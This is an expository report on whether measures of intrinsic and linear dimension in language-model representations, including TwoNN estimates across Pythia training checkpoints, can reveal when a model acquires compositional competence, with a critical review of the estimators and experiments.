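# Can the Geometry of a Language Model's Representations Show When It Learns Compositional Structure?

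## What is compositional competence, and why might it show in a model's internal geometry?

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they are combined, determine the meaning of the whole. Most contemporary work in semantics presupposes it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, illustrate it with the sentence "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine into the meaning of "the kitten", "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into the meaning of the verb phrase, and these combine into the meaning of the sentence. Someone can understand this sentence the first time they see it, and if they also know the word "puppy", they can understand "the puppy sleeps quietly". A finite vocabulary and a few rules are therefore enough to understand an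 enormous number of sentences.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody gives it a grammar or a dictionary, yet Nefdt and Potts think that large models arrive at a partial compositional analysis of language just from imitating text. If they are right, a model must acquire this ability during training. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, propose that the dimension of a model's internal representations reflects composition, and that changes in dimension can signal when the model acquires it. Testing that proposal requires care with the word "compositional", which researchers apply to four different things.

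### Phrases, languages, behaviour and representations

Linguists often judge compositionality phrase by phrase. "Silver table" is compositional because anyone who knows both words can work out what it means, but "silver spoon", as an idiom for inherited wealth, is not. The distinction isn't sharp. "Pull strings" is an idiom for using one's influence, but Nefdt and Potts point out that people also say "pull legal strings", where "legal" changes the meaning in a regular way, so the idiom's parts seem to contribute to its meaning.

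In another sense, a language or any collection of sentences is more compositional when it uses more of the combinations its vocabulary allows. Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Language use is only sparsely compositional*, measured this for English adjectives and nouns. Their corpus held 25 million adjective-noun pairs, of which 4.4 million were distinct. When they drew 25 million pairs at random, keeping each word as frequent as it is in the corpus, they got 8.9 million distinct pairs. So English uses about half the variety that free combination would produce. Some of the missing pairs are nonsense (people gave "yellow certainty" 1 out of 7 for making sense), but others are sensible and just rare, such as "lucky grandmother", which scored 7. This sense has little to do with idioms, since a text in which every dog is blue and every cat is red could be literal throughout and still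 use few of the possible combinations.

A model's behaviour is compositional when it handles new combinations correctly, but the model may do this by means other than composition. It could use analogy. Asked whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf, a model could borrow the answer from similar adjective-noun pairs instead of working it out from "counterfeit" and "scarf". *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examines this alternative and supports the view that people, at least, must have a compositional mechanism. A model could also exploit a shortcut in the test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) discusses SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. Its designers meant it to test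 composition, but later work argued that simple modelling tricks can achieve good scores without structured representations.

Whether a model's representations are compositional is a separate question from whether its behaviour is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people who understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because their mental representations have parts that can be rearranged. Their argument was about representations, but Vegner and colleagues complain that most benchmarks presented as a response to it test only behaviour.

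A model's internal states can contain information about the right answer even when the model answers wrongly. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) asked twelve open models the same questions and examined both their answers and their internal states. One of the datasets, AddOne, tests whether an adjective preserves an inference. A runner who set a new record also set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief may not be the arrest of a thief. LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 77.97 out of 100 on AddOne, while the version further trained to follow instructions scored 18.01. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states predicted the right answer better than chance, across models and layers.

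The significance of this is unclear. Three of the twelve models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne. Five scored exactly 33.33 on a second dataset, which tests whether a model can infer that a red car is a red vehicle but not that a small elephant is a small animal. A model gets 33.33 on an evenly split yes-or-no test by giving the same answer every time, so the low scores may partly reflect a failure to handle the question format. The classifiers are also limited because, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, they show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

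In this report, compositional competence is the ability to process new combinations of known words from the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined. It is a property of the model, so the model's behaviour and representations can both provide evidence of it. The compositionality of a dataset is a separate property, which an experimenter can set. The main rival explanation for any apparent sign of competence is that the model has learned surface statistics. These are properties of word strings that a model can pick up without grasping meaning or structure, such as word frequency, which words occur near each other, the frequency of particular runs of words (n-grams), and sentence length.

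Competence also comes in degrees. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity can handle familiar words in new combinations, but only if each word appears in a grammatical position where the learner has seen it before. A learner with strong systematicity can also handle words in positions where it hasn't seen them, including inside embedded clauses. A model could reach the weak level long before the strong one, and then there would be more than one point in training to look for.

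### What a researcher can observe inside a model

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every token, using that token and the ones before it. The vector the model computes for an input at a given layer is its representation of that input.

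In models of this kind, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Lee and colleagues use the last-token representation for that reason. It also gives them one vector per sentence at each layer, even when sentences differ slightly in their number of tokens. However, this vector carries information about the last word in particular, and the model computes it to predict what comes next, so it may not preserve everything in the sentence.

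At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step. A researcher can feed the same sentences to checkpoints from many stages of training and see how the representations change.

Few developers had released many training checkpoints when *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared the public families of models. It counted 30 checkpoints for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. The paper's own suite, also called Pythia, has 154 for each model. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a large English text collection, and once on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every model saw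 the same data in the same order. These features make Pythia well suited to studying how representations develop, and others have chosen it for the same reasons. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of the topology of representations, describes the checkpoints as its main interest in the suite.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training began, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and after that at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a change first seen at step 1,000 could have arisen anywhere in the preceding 488 steps, or about a billion tokens of text. The change in dimension that Lee and colleagues report falls in this region.

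### Why free combination might raise the dimension

A representation is a list of 512 numbers in the smallest of these eight Pythia models and 5,120 in the largest. Each sentence is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions. Ten thousand sentences form a cloud of points, and the question is what shape that cloud has.

Imagine a sheet of paper curled up in the middle of a room. The sheet extends in all three directions of the room: length, width and height. But an ant on the paper needs only two numbers to give its position, one along the sheet and one across it. The sheet's intrinsic dimension (ID), the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a point on it, is two. Its linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to contain it, is three. (For real data, researchers settle for the directions that capture a set share of the variation.)

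Neuroscientists draw the same distinction for recordings of brain cells. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes a study of cells in mice that respond to the direction of the head. The joint activity of the cells traced out a ring, so a single coordinate described it, although the ring was so twisted that it extended in many more directions. Position on the ring matched the direction the mouse was facing. That match makes the case persuasive, and counting dimensions doesn't reveal it. Lee and colleagues list a similar limitation of their own work, noting that dimension measures how complex the features are but doesn't show what they are.

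The underlying idea is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data with many measurements per item tend to lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. (A manifold is, roughly, a possibly curved surface with any number of dimensions.) Sentences are separate items and don't form a continuous surface, so the hypothesis doesn't strictly apply to language. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their estimates as the dimension the points would have if they had come from such a surface.

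To work out what the dimension should be for a given set of sentences, Lee and colleagues start from two tiny languages with the same six content words.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | blue dog, blue cat, red dog, red cat | blue dog, red cat |
| Verb | runs, talks | runs, talks |
| Possible sentences | 8 | 4 |
| Degrees of freedom | 3 | 2 |

The degrees of freedom are the choices a speaker can make independently when producing a sentence. In system A, the speaker picks an adjective, a noun and a verb. In system B, the adjective determines the noun, which leaves one choice for the pair and one for the verb. A is therefore more compositional than B in the system-level sense.

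Suppose that each slot has fifty words instead of two, and that the model's vector for a sentence is the sum *h* = *a* + *n* + *v*, where the adjective, noun and verb each move the point along a different direction. The points for system A's sentences then fill out a box. In system B, each adjective is paired with its own noun, so *a* and *n* can't vary separately, and the points lie on a sheet inside the box. The sheet may bend, but two coordinates are enough to describe it. A model that encodes all three words would therefore have higher-dimensional representations for A than for B.

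Real models can depart from this idealised picture. If the last-token vector kept no information about the adjective, both systems would have two dimensions. A single slot can also take up several coordinates, because nouns differ in more than one way (animals differ in size, in habitat and in how dangerous they are). So we shouldn't expect the ID to equal the number of free choices. Lee and colleagues predict only that the more compositional system will have more complex representations.

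A more serious problem is that the two systems also differ in their surface statistics. Each word is equally frequent in both, but "blue cat" occurs in A and never in B. A program that only counted neighbouring words could tell the systems apart without any information about what "cat" means. We would expect a higher dimension for A from a model with compositional competence, but also from one that only tracks which words have appeared together.

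### Three claims that need different evidence

It helps, then, to split the proposal into three claims:

- (a) In a trained model, dimension reflects how freely words combine.
- (b) During training, dimension changes when abilities appear.
- (c) That change marks compositional competence in particular.

Claim (a) is about a trained model. To test it, an experimenter builds datasets that share their words and sentence length but differ in their degrees of freedom, then compares the dimension of the model's representations of each. A positive result wouldn't be evidence of learning, because even a network with random weights turns different words into different vectors, so it might show a higher dimension for system A before any training.

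Testing claim (b) requires measuring both dimension and ability at the same training checkpoints. If the dimension shifts when scores start to rise, that supports the claim. But a model learns many things early in training, including which words are common and which tend to follow which, so two changes between the same pair of checkpoints may be unrelated.

Claim (c) is by far the strongest, and supporting it requires a case that separates compositional competence from knowledge of surface statistics. For instance, one could test whether the change in dimension still appears in a model that learns word statistics but never learns to compose. Lee and colleagues instead move from (b) to (c) by treating a model's scores on general language benchmarks as a cue to composition. They argue that complex linguistic abilities require compositional understanding "by definition". That may well be true,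 but a model might not need those abilities to score well on the benchmarks. Vegner and colleagues give a cautionary example from animal psychology. Experimenters credited certain animals with understanding "same" and "different" because they could match pairs of shapes, but further experiments found that some of them were responding only to how much variety a set of items contained.

If claim (c) held, a researcher could tell when a model learned compositional structure without asking it any questions. This would be useful because test scores can lag behind competence. Vegner and colleagues compare the model to a small child who may understand that hidden objects continue to exist but fails to show it in the experiment because they are distracted or uninterested.

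Knowing when a change happened would also help a researcher look for its causes. Pythia's developers published the training data in the order used for training, so anyone who could place a change between two checkpoints could read the text that came before it, check whether larger models change sooner, and retrain a model on altered data to see whether the timing shifts. Biderman and colleagues have already done some of this for other properties. They found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. They also retrained models with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones over the last 7% or 21% of training, which reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Researchers could use the same methods to study composition, but only if they had the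 right date. If the dimension followed word statistics instead, a researcher who relied on it would search the wrong part of the training data for the origins of composition.

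## How is the dimension of a set of representations measured?

Estimates of ID use the distances between neighbouring points, while linear measures of dimension use how variance is spread across directions. Both can be inaccurate in ways that matter for claims (a) to (c).

### Estimating ID from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which is the method Lee and colleagues use for ID. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the second nearest. TwoNN uses only their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁, which is never less than 1.

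Suppose that the points around the chosen one lie scattered at random, with even density, on a surface whose dimension is ID. The amount of surface within a distance r of the point then grows as r^ID. Halving the distance leaves half the amount on a line, a quarter on a sheet and an eighth in a solid. Now hold the second neighbour's distance r₂ fixed. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere closer than that, so the chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the point is (1/μ)^ID. That is also the chance that the ratio of the two distances is μ or more. The probability of a ratio below μ is therefore

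F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−ID).

The density of the points has dropped out of the formula, so the method works without knowing it. Differentiating F gives the probability density of a single ratio, ID × μ^(−ID−1). For N points with independent ratios, the log-likelihood is N log ID − (ID + 1) Σ log μ, where the sum runs over the points. It is highest when N/ID equals Σ log μ, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is

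ID = N / Σ log μ.

Three points with ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10, for instance, would give 3/0.164, or about 18.

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the ratios instead of maximising the likelihood, and they drop the largest 10% because a few extreme ratios can distort the fit. For heavy-tailed data of dimension 20, they estimated 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the extremes. For 2,500 points on a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

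The estimate depends on very small differences in distance, especially when the ID is high. Setting F to one half gives the median ratio, 2^(1/ID). (*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, a 2026 paper, writes TwoNN in the equivalent form log 2 / log μ.) The median is about 1.072 for an ID of 10 and 1.014 for an ID of 50, where a typical point's second neighbour is only 1.4% further away than its first. If something unrelated to dimension added 0.005 to every log ratio, it would lower an estimate of 10 to 9.5 and an estimate of 50 to 40.

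Random error is a smaller problem. The standard error for N independent ratios is about ID/√N, or 1% of the estimate for 10,000 sentences. Estimates from repeated samples will therefore agree closely even if they are all wrong by the same amount, so narrow error bars on a plot of ID are not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

High dimension is one source of systematic error. The derivation requires even density out to the second neighbour, which is plausible only if that neighbour is close. But halving the distances between neighbours takes 2^ID times as many points, or about a thousand times as many for ID 10 and a million billion for ID 50. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, advise treating estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation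 in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN on 5,000 points drawn evenly from balls of known dimension. It underestimated the dimension, and by more as the true dimension rose. A difference in dimension between two high-dimensional clouds therefore tends to look smaller than it is.

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, using one random number per point, and added a little noise to each coordinate. The true ID was 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. Over distances as short as those between a point and its two nearest neighbours, the noise scattered the points in all three dimensions and hid the curve.

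### What changes when the neighbours are further away

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed an earlier maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004, which uses the nearest m neighbours instead of two. At a single point, the estimate is

1 / [average of log(r_m / r_i) for i = 1, …, m − 1],

where r_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour. With m = 2, the only ratio left is r₂/r₁, and averaging the bracketed term over all the points before inverting it gives TwoNN. Lee and colleagues checked their results with this estimator and found them nearly identical. That is weaker support than it may seem, because both methods rely on ratios of neighbour distances and on even local density, so they are likely to share their errors.

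GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti and colleagues, compares any two neighbours, the n₁-th and the n₂-th. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) gives the probability density of their ratio as

f(μ) = ID (μ^ID − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [μ^((n₂−1)ID+1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)],

where B is the Beta function, here a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, this is the TwoNN density again. Researchers usually make n₂ twice n₁, comparing, say, the 32nd and 64th neighbours. Beyond the TwoNN case no formula then gives the best ID directly, so a computer has to search for the value with the highest likelihood. The reward is that each ratio becomes more informative: in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the likelihood curves for different IDs overlap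 less and less as the neighbours get more distant.

The neighbourhood scale determines which features of the cloud affect the estimate. On the noisy spiral, near neighbours mostly reflect the noise and more distant ones reflect the curve. But at very large scales, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, the curvature of the surface can distort estimates. Density is also less likely to be even over a wider region, and *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) counts it as an advantage of TwoNN that it needs even density only over a small one. In a language model, a sentence's nearest neighbours may all end in the same word. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found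 that the number of different final words can reverse which of two datasets has the higher ID.

Cheng and colleagues compute the ID at many scales and choose by eye a scale where the estimate levels off. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) makes this choice separately for each model and checkpoint. This is a sensible way to get a stable value at each checkpoint, but if the chosen scale differs between two checkpoints, a change in ID could partly reflect the change in scale. Reporting the ID at every scale for each checkpoint would let readers compare checkpoints at the same scale and see whether this happens.

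### Linear measures

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives that direction's share of the variance, *p*.

Researchers turn the shares into a single number in several ways. Lee and colleagues count components at 99%, the smallest number of directions whose shares add up to at least 0.99. The participation ratio is 1/Σp². It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and it falls as the variance concentrates in a few of them. RankMe, a form of effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, exp(−Σ p log p). It behaves similarly but gives more weight to minor directions. The eigenvalue decay rate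 is the number α for which the i-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/i^α. A higher α means that fewer directions matter, so α rises as the other measures fall.

The table compares three of them on a cloud with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and on two larger clouds with known decay rates.

| Measure | Shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1,000 directions, α = 1 | 1,000 directions, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
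| Components at 99% | 3 | 928 | 57 |
| RankMe | 2.83 | 180 | 5.1 |
| Participation ratio | 2.67 | 34 | 2.5 |

For the small cloud, the participation ratio is 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 2.67. The entropy is 1.04, and its exponential is 2.83. All three measures roughly agree for this cloud, but when α is 1 they differ by a factor of up to 27. The count at 99% is so high because it includes many directions with hardly any variance, and each of the last hundred holds less than 0.02% of the total.

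Papers on effective rank also differ in whether they compute the entropy from eigenvalues or singular values. Schulte and Rügamer use eigenvalues but note that the original effective rank used singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The small cloud scores 2.83 with eigenvalues and 2.96 with singular values, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which version each paper uses.

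Lee and colleagues computed the participation ratio but declined to interpret it. For ordinary sentences it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, although a curved surface can't have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it. They suggest that the participation ratio was too low to describe the containing space, because that many directions explained only 60–80% of the variance. This is a good reason not to use it as the size of that space. The two estimates are still consistent, because the participation ratio doesn't count every direction that a cloud occupies. In the table it is 34 for a cloud that extends in 1,000 directions. It remains a reasonable measure of how evenly the variance spreads, which matters for interpreting ID.

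### How the number of sentences affects the result

With too few inputs, the participation ratio comes out too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the size of the error:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true,

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of neurons sampled from a larger population. A researcher studying a language model can read every neuron, so the 1/Q term drops out. With 48 sentences, clouds whose true participation ratios are 50 and 100 would then score about 24 and 32, and most of the difference between them would disappear. With 10,000 sentences, they would score about 50 and 99.

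The error arises because the usual calculation includes terms that pair a sentence with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over combinations of distinct sentences and, where necessary, distinct neurons. They tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last-token representations of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected value stayed nearly constant as they reduced the sample. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected value was far too low, although it kept the same overall pattern across layers. The correction applies to the participation ratio, not to a count at 99% or a RankMe score.

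They also describe TwoNN as unaffected by sample size, but this doesn't hold when the data contain noise. Facco and colleagues put points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added more, because neighbouring points became close enough for the noise to matter. Chun and colleagues' local version of their own estimator recovered the true dimension of noisy artificial data where TwoNN greatly overestimated it. However, its noise correction needs two measurements of each input with independent noise. A language model normally computes the same vector each time it processes a sentence, so there is no such noise to remove. The nearest equivalent is variation unrelated to the property under study, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove it.

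Another approach is to estimate how the error depends on sample size and extrapolate. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a jackknife correction that does this by recomputing a nearest-neighbour estimate on random subsamples, with fewer neighbours in the smaller ones, and fitting a curve to the results.

### Do the estimates track dimension at all?

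Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They argue that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer of a network to the next, yet estimates of it routinely do.

Their proof depends on a limit to how much a layer can stretch distances. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Linear layers, the usual activation functions and normalisation layers are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, which brings in information from other tokens, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded.

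If the data have dimension d at a point, the share of the data within distance r of that point shrinks roughly as r^d as r approaches zero. A layer with Lipschitz constant L sends all of that data to within Lr of the point's new position, so the ball of radius Lr there holds at least as large a share of the data as the original ball did. The constant L doesn't affect the exponent, so the dimension at the new position can't be higher than d. It can be lower, as when a layer flattens a sheet into a line.

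However, estimates rise in the early layers of image networks such as AlexNet and ResNet. Schulte and Rügamer also found that they rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using GRIDE on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. If the estimates were merely too low by a consistent amount, they would still fall or stay level when the true dimension did. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates aren't informative about the true dimension, even in relative terms.

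The argument is strong for the image networks, where the measurements covered a layer's whole output, but weaker for the language models, where they covered only the last token's vector. The theorem limits the dimension of a layer's output for all tokens together. The last token's vector is only part of that output, and each layer can add information to it from earlier tokens. For example, in the sentences about blue and red dogs and cats that run or talk, the vector at the last word initially depends only on whether that word is "runs" or "talks". After attention brings in the adjective and noun, the vector can depend on all three choices. If those choices were continuous quantities, the last token's true dimension could rise from one to three without violating the theorem.

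Schulte and Rügamer also investigated what affects the estimates, which matters more for work on composition. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1 and so raised the estimated ID. They ruled out layer width as the cause because it was constant within each model, and the average angle between representations because it barely changed from layer to layer. The length of the vectors, however, grew in a pattern similar to that of the neighbour distances.

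Length can't be a complete explanation, though. Doubling every vector doubles r₁ and r₂ and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the expansion must be uneven to affect the ID. Schulte and Rügamer therefore examined how the variance is distributed among directions, and found that the entropy of this distribution rose and fell across layers in nearly the same pattern as ID. (This entropy is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of RankMe.) They suggest that ID estimates reflect the spread of variance across linear directions. Their evidence is that the two curves look similar across language and image models, which doesn't establish that one causes the other.

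### Comparisons between datasets and checkpoints

The theorem concerns successive layers of one network, but claim (a) compares two datasets at the same layer. Each dataset's dimension at that layer can be no higher than it was at the input. The theorem still allows a dataset that starts with three degrees of freedom to have a higher dimension at a later layer than one that starts with two. Claims (b) and (c) compare two checkpoints, which are two different functions applied to the same sentences. Neither checkpoint's output is the input to the other, so the dimension could rise or fall between them.

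The work on what drives the estimates also applies to both comparisons, because if ID can rise between layers when the variance spreads out, it could rise between datasets or checkpoints for the same reason. One result seems to count against this explanation. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words of their sentences, ID fell while linear dimension rose. But they measured linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, which could rise because of many directions with very little variance, even if the variance as a whole became more concentrated. Computing RankMe on the same representations would be a more direct test. If RankMe also fell, a change in the spread of variance could still explain the fall in ID.

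Text raises a further problem because sentences form a countable set, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the representations at every layer of a language model have dimension zero. On the strict definition, the true ID is therefore zero for every dataset at every checkpoint, so it can't be used to detect changes in the model.

The strict definition need not be the goal. It describes what happens as distances shrink to zero, and Facco and colleagues had already argued that this limit can be the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a large molecule, whose atoms can all move slightly in every direction. With infinitely many observations, an estimator that followed the strict definition would count all those movements, but it is more useful to count only the directions in which the molecule moves appreciably. An ID for sentences could likewise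 describe the cloud at the distances that separate the sentences.

Discreteness still causes a practical problem, because changing the number of free choices also changes how thoroughly a sample covers the possible sentences. Lee and colleagues' most constrained dataset has three free choices with fifty options each, or 125,000 possible sentences. In a random sample of 10,000, about 8% of the sentences would have an exact duplicate, which makes r₁ zero and the ratio undefined unless the duplicates are removed. A typical sentence would also differ from about twelve others in the sample in only one of the three choices. In their freest dataset, which has twelve choices with fifty options each, a sentence and its closest match would usually share just three or four of the twelve words. So even with equal sample sizes, TwoNN measures distances between close variants in one dataset and between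 mostly unrelated sentences in the other.

I think the estimate is useful even if it isn't the true dimension of anything. N / Σ log μ is a definite property of a cloud of points, and if it reliably differs between datasets or changes at a particular stage of training, that fact about the model's representations needs an explanation. But treating ID as a descriptive statistic gives up the simplest argument for expecting it to reflect composition, which was that a surface generated by three free choices needs three coordinates. Experiments then have to establish the connection between ID and free combination, by varying the degrees of freedom and holding fixed whatever else affects the distances between neighbours.

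## In a trained model, does dimension reflect how freely words combine?

To test claim (a), Lee and colleagues needed sentences whose words could combine more or less freely while the words themselves stayed the same. They wrote a small grammar to produce them. Every sentence in the main experiment follows one template, with capitals marking the slots that vary:

*The QUALITY NATIONALITY JOB ACTION the SIZE TEXTURE COLOUR ANIMAL then ACTION the SIZE QUALITY NATIONALITY JOB.*

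Each slot has a list of 50 words, drawn up with the help of GPT-4. One possible sentence is "The awful Norwegian plumber vaccinates the microscopic crunchy turquoise whale then distrusts the inflated counterfeit Samoan ichthyologist". The verbs suit their objects, so "pets the whale" can appear but "types the whale" can't. Many of the sentences are still absurd, but anyone who knows the words can understand them. A model is very unlikely to have seen any of these sentences in training.

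### Tying neighbouring words together

The coupling factor, k, controls how freely the words combine. When k is 1, a program picks the word for each slot independently. When k is 2, it ties the slots together in pairs, so the first word on one list always appears with the first word on the next list, the second with the second, and so on. This reduces the possible word combinations for each pair of slots from 2,500 to 50. When k is 3, the groups have three slots, so "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur, but "strong French doctor" can't.

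| Coupling factor k | Degrees of freedom | Possible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25 million |
| 4 | 3 | 125,000 |

Coupling doesn't change the frequency of each word, which stays at 1 in 50 for its slot, or lexical diversity, because every sentence still ends in one of the same 50 jobs. But it changes n-gram frequencies. In 10,000 sentences, a given pair of neighbouring words appears about 4 times if the words are independent and about 200 times if they are tied.

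Lee and colleagues give the number of slots as 12, but their printed template has 13, which is the number a 17-word sentence with four fixed words needs. Their sampling procedure moves through the slots in twos, threes or fours, which fits 12 exactly but would leave one slot over with 13. If that slot varied freely, the four datasets would have 13, 7, 5 and 4 degrees of freedom. Their order would stay the same, as would the difference of 9 between the first and the last.

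For each value of k, Lee and colleagues also made a shuffled version of the dataset by randomly reordering the words within each sentence, which gave them four coherent and four shuffled datasets. They drew five samples of 10,000 sentences from each and ran them through nine models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At every layer, they measured ID with TwoNN and linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance.

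### Freer combination raises both kinds of dimension

In the fully trained models, ID and linear dimension both rose as k fell. The ID curves of the four coherent datasets were in the predicted order at every layer and did not overlap, and the five samples hardly differed. Llama and Mistral showed the same pattern, as did shorter grammars of 8, 11 and 15 words. This is good evidence for claim (a), at least for the direction of the effect.

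The size of the effect is harder to explain. Between k = 1 and k = 4, the ID of coherent text fell by about 25, although the degrees of freedom fell by only 9. The difference might arise because a single slot can take up several coordinates. But some of it may come from sampling, since 10,000 sentences include many close variants when k is 4 and hardly any when k is 1.

Changing the length of the sentences gives another reason not to read ID as a count of free choices. The 11-word grammar has 9 slots and the 17-word grammar has 13, so at k = 1 the longer one allows four more independent choices. Yet ID levelled off at around 11 words, so these extra choices changed it little, even though removing choices by coupling changed it a lot. ID may have levelled off because the last token's vector contains little information about words far back in the sentence, or TwoNN's tendency to underestimate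 high dimensions may have hidden an increase.

### Linear dimension grows with the model

The two measures change very differently as models get larger. Lee and colleagues averaged each measure over a model's layers and fitted a straight line relating the average to the model's width, the number of entries in each representation. The slopes below are for the seven Pythia models, in dimensions per 1,000 units of width.

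| k | Linear, coherent | Linear, shuffled | ID, coherent | ID, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 624 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 427 | 619 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 401 | 615 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 357 | 611 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Linear dimension followed model width almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, and reached the thousands, while intrinsic dimension (ID) stayed in the tens. The contrast was sharper on ordinary text from the Pile, where each additional 1,000 units of width added 812 linear dimensions and 1.7 intrinsic ones.

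Lee and colleagues infer from the flat ID curves that models recover the degrees of freedom behind their inputs once they perform well enough. The evidence for flatness is weaker than the small slopes make it look. A slope of 2.3 dimensions per 1,000 units of width adds up to nearly 11 dimensions between widths of 512 and 5,120, which is a lot when the ID is in the tens. The line fits loosely (correlation 0.63, p = 0.13), so the data from seven models neither establish an increase nor rule one out. The increase for shuffled text is smaller but statistically significant.

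The linear figures also show that a sentence's vector in the largest model depends on which words occur together, as well as on each word separately. If the vector were just a sum of separate contributions from its words, each choice among 50 options could add at most 49 directions, because the differences among 50 points span at most 49 directions. Coherent sentences with k = 4 involve three such choices, so their vectors would vary along at most 147 directions. But the fitted line for these sentences' linear dimension rises by about 1,640 between widths of 512 and 5,120, so the largest model must use far more than 147.

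Compositional competence requires a model's representations to depend in some way on how words combine, but this dependence doesn't prove competence. Any network with nonlinear layers mixes its inputs, and many of the extra directions may hold very little variance.

### What shuffling does

Shuffling lowered ID to a narrow, low range (the shuffling collapse) and raised linear dimension. The shuffled datasets kept their order, with ID highest at k = 1 and lowest at k = 4, but their IDs were much closer together than those of the coherent datasets. Shuffling also removed most of coupling's effect on linear dimension, so the slopes for shuffled text were nearly equal.

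Lee and colleagues use shuffling to separate form from meaning, because coupling changes both together. A shuffled sentence keeps its words but, in their view, loses its meaning. They attribute the fall in ID to this loss, though shuffling also changes other things, including which words can come last. Shuffling doesn't cause this fall early in training, which they take as further support.

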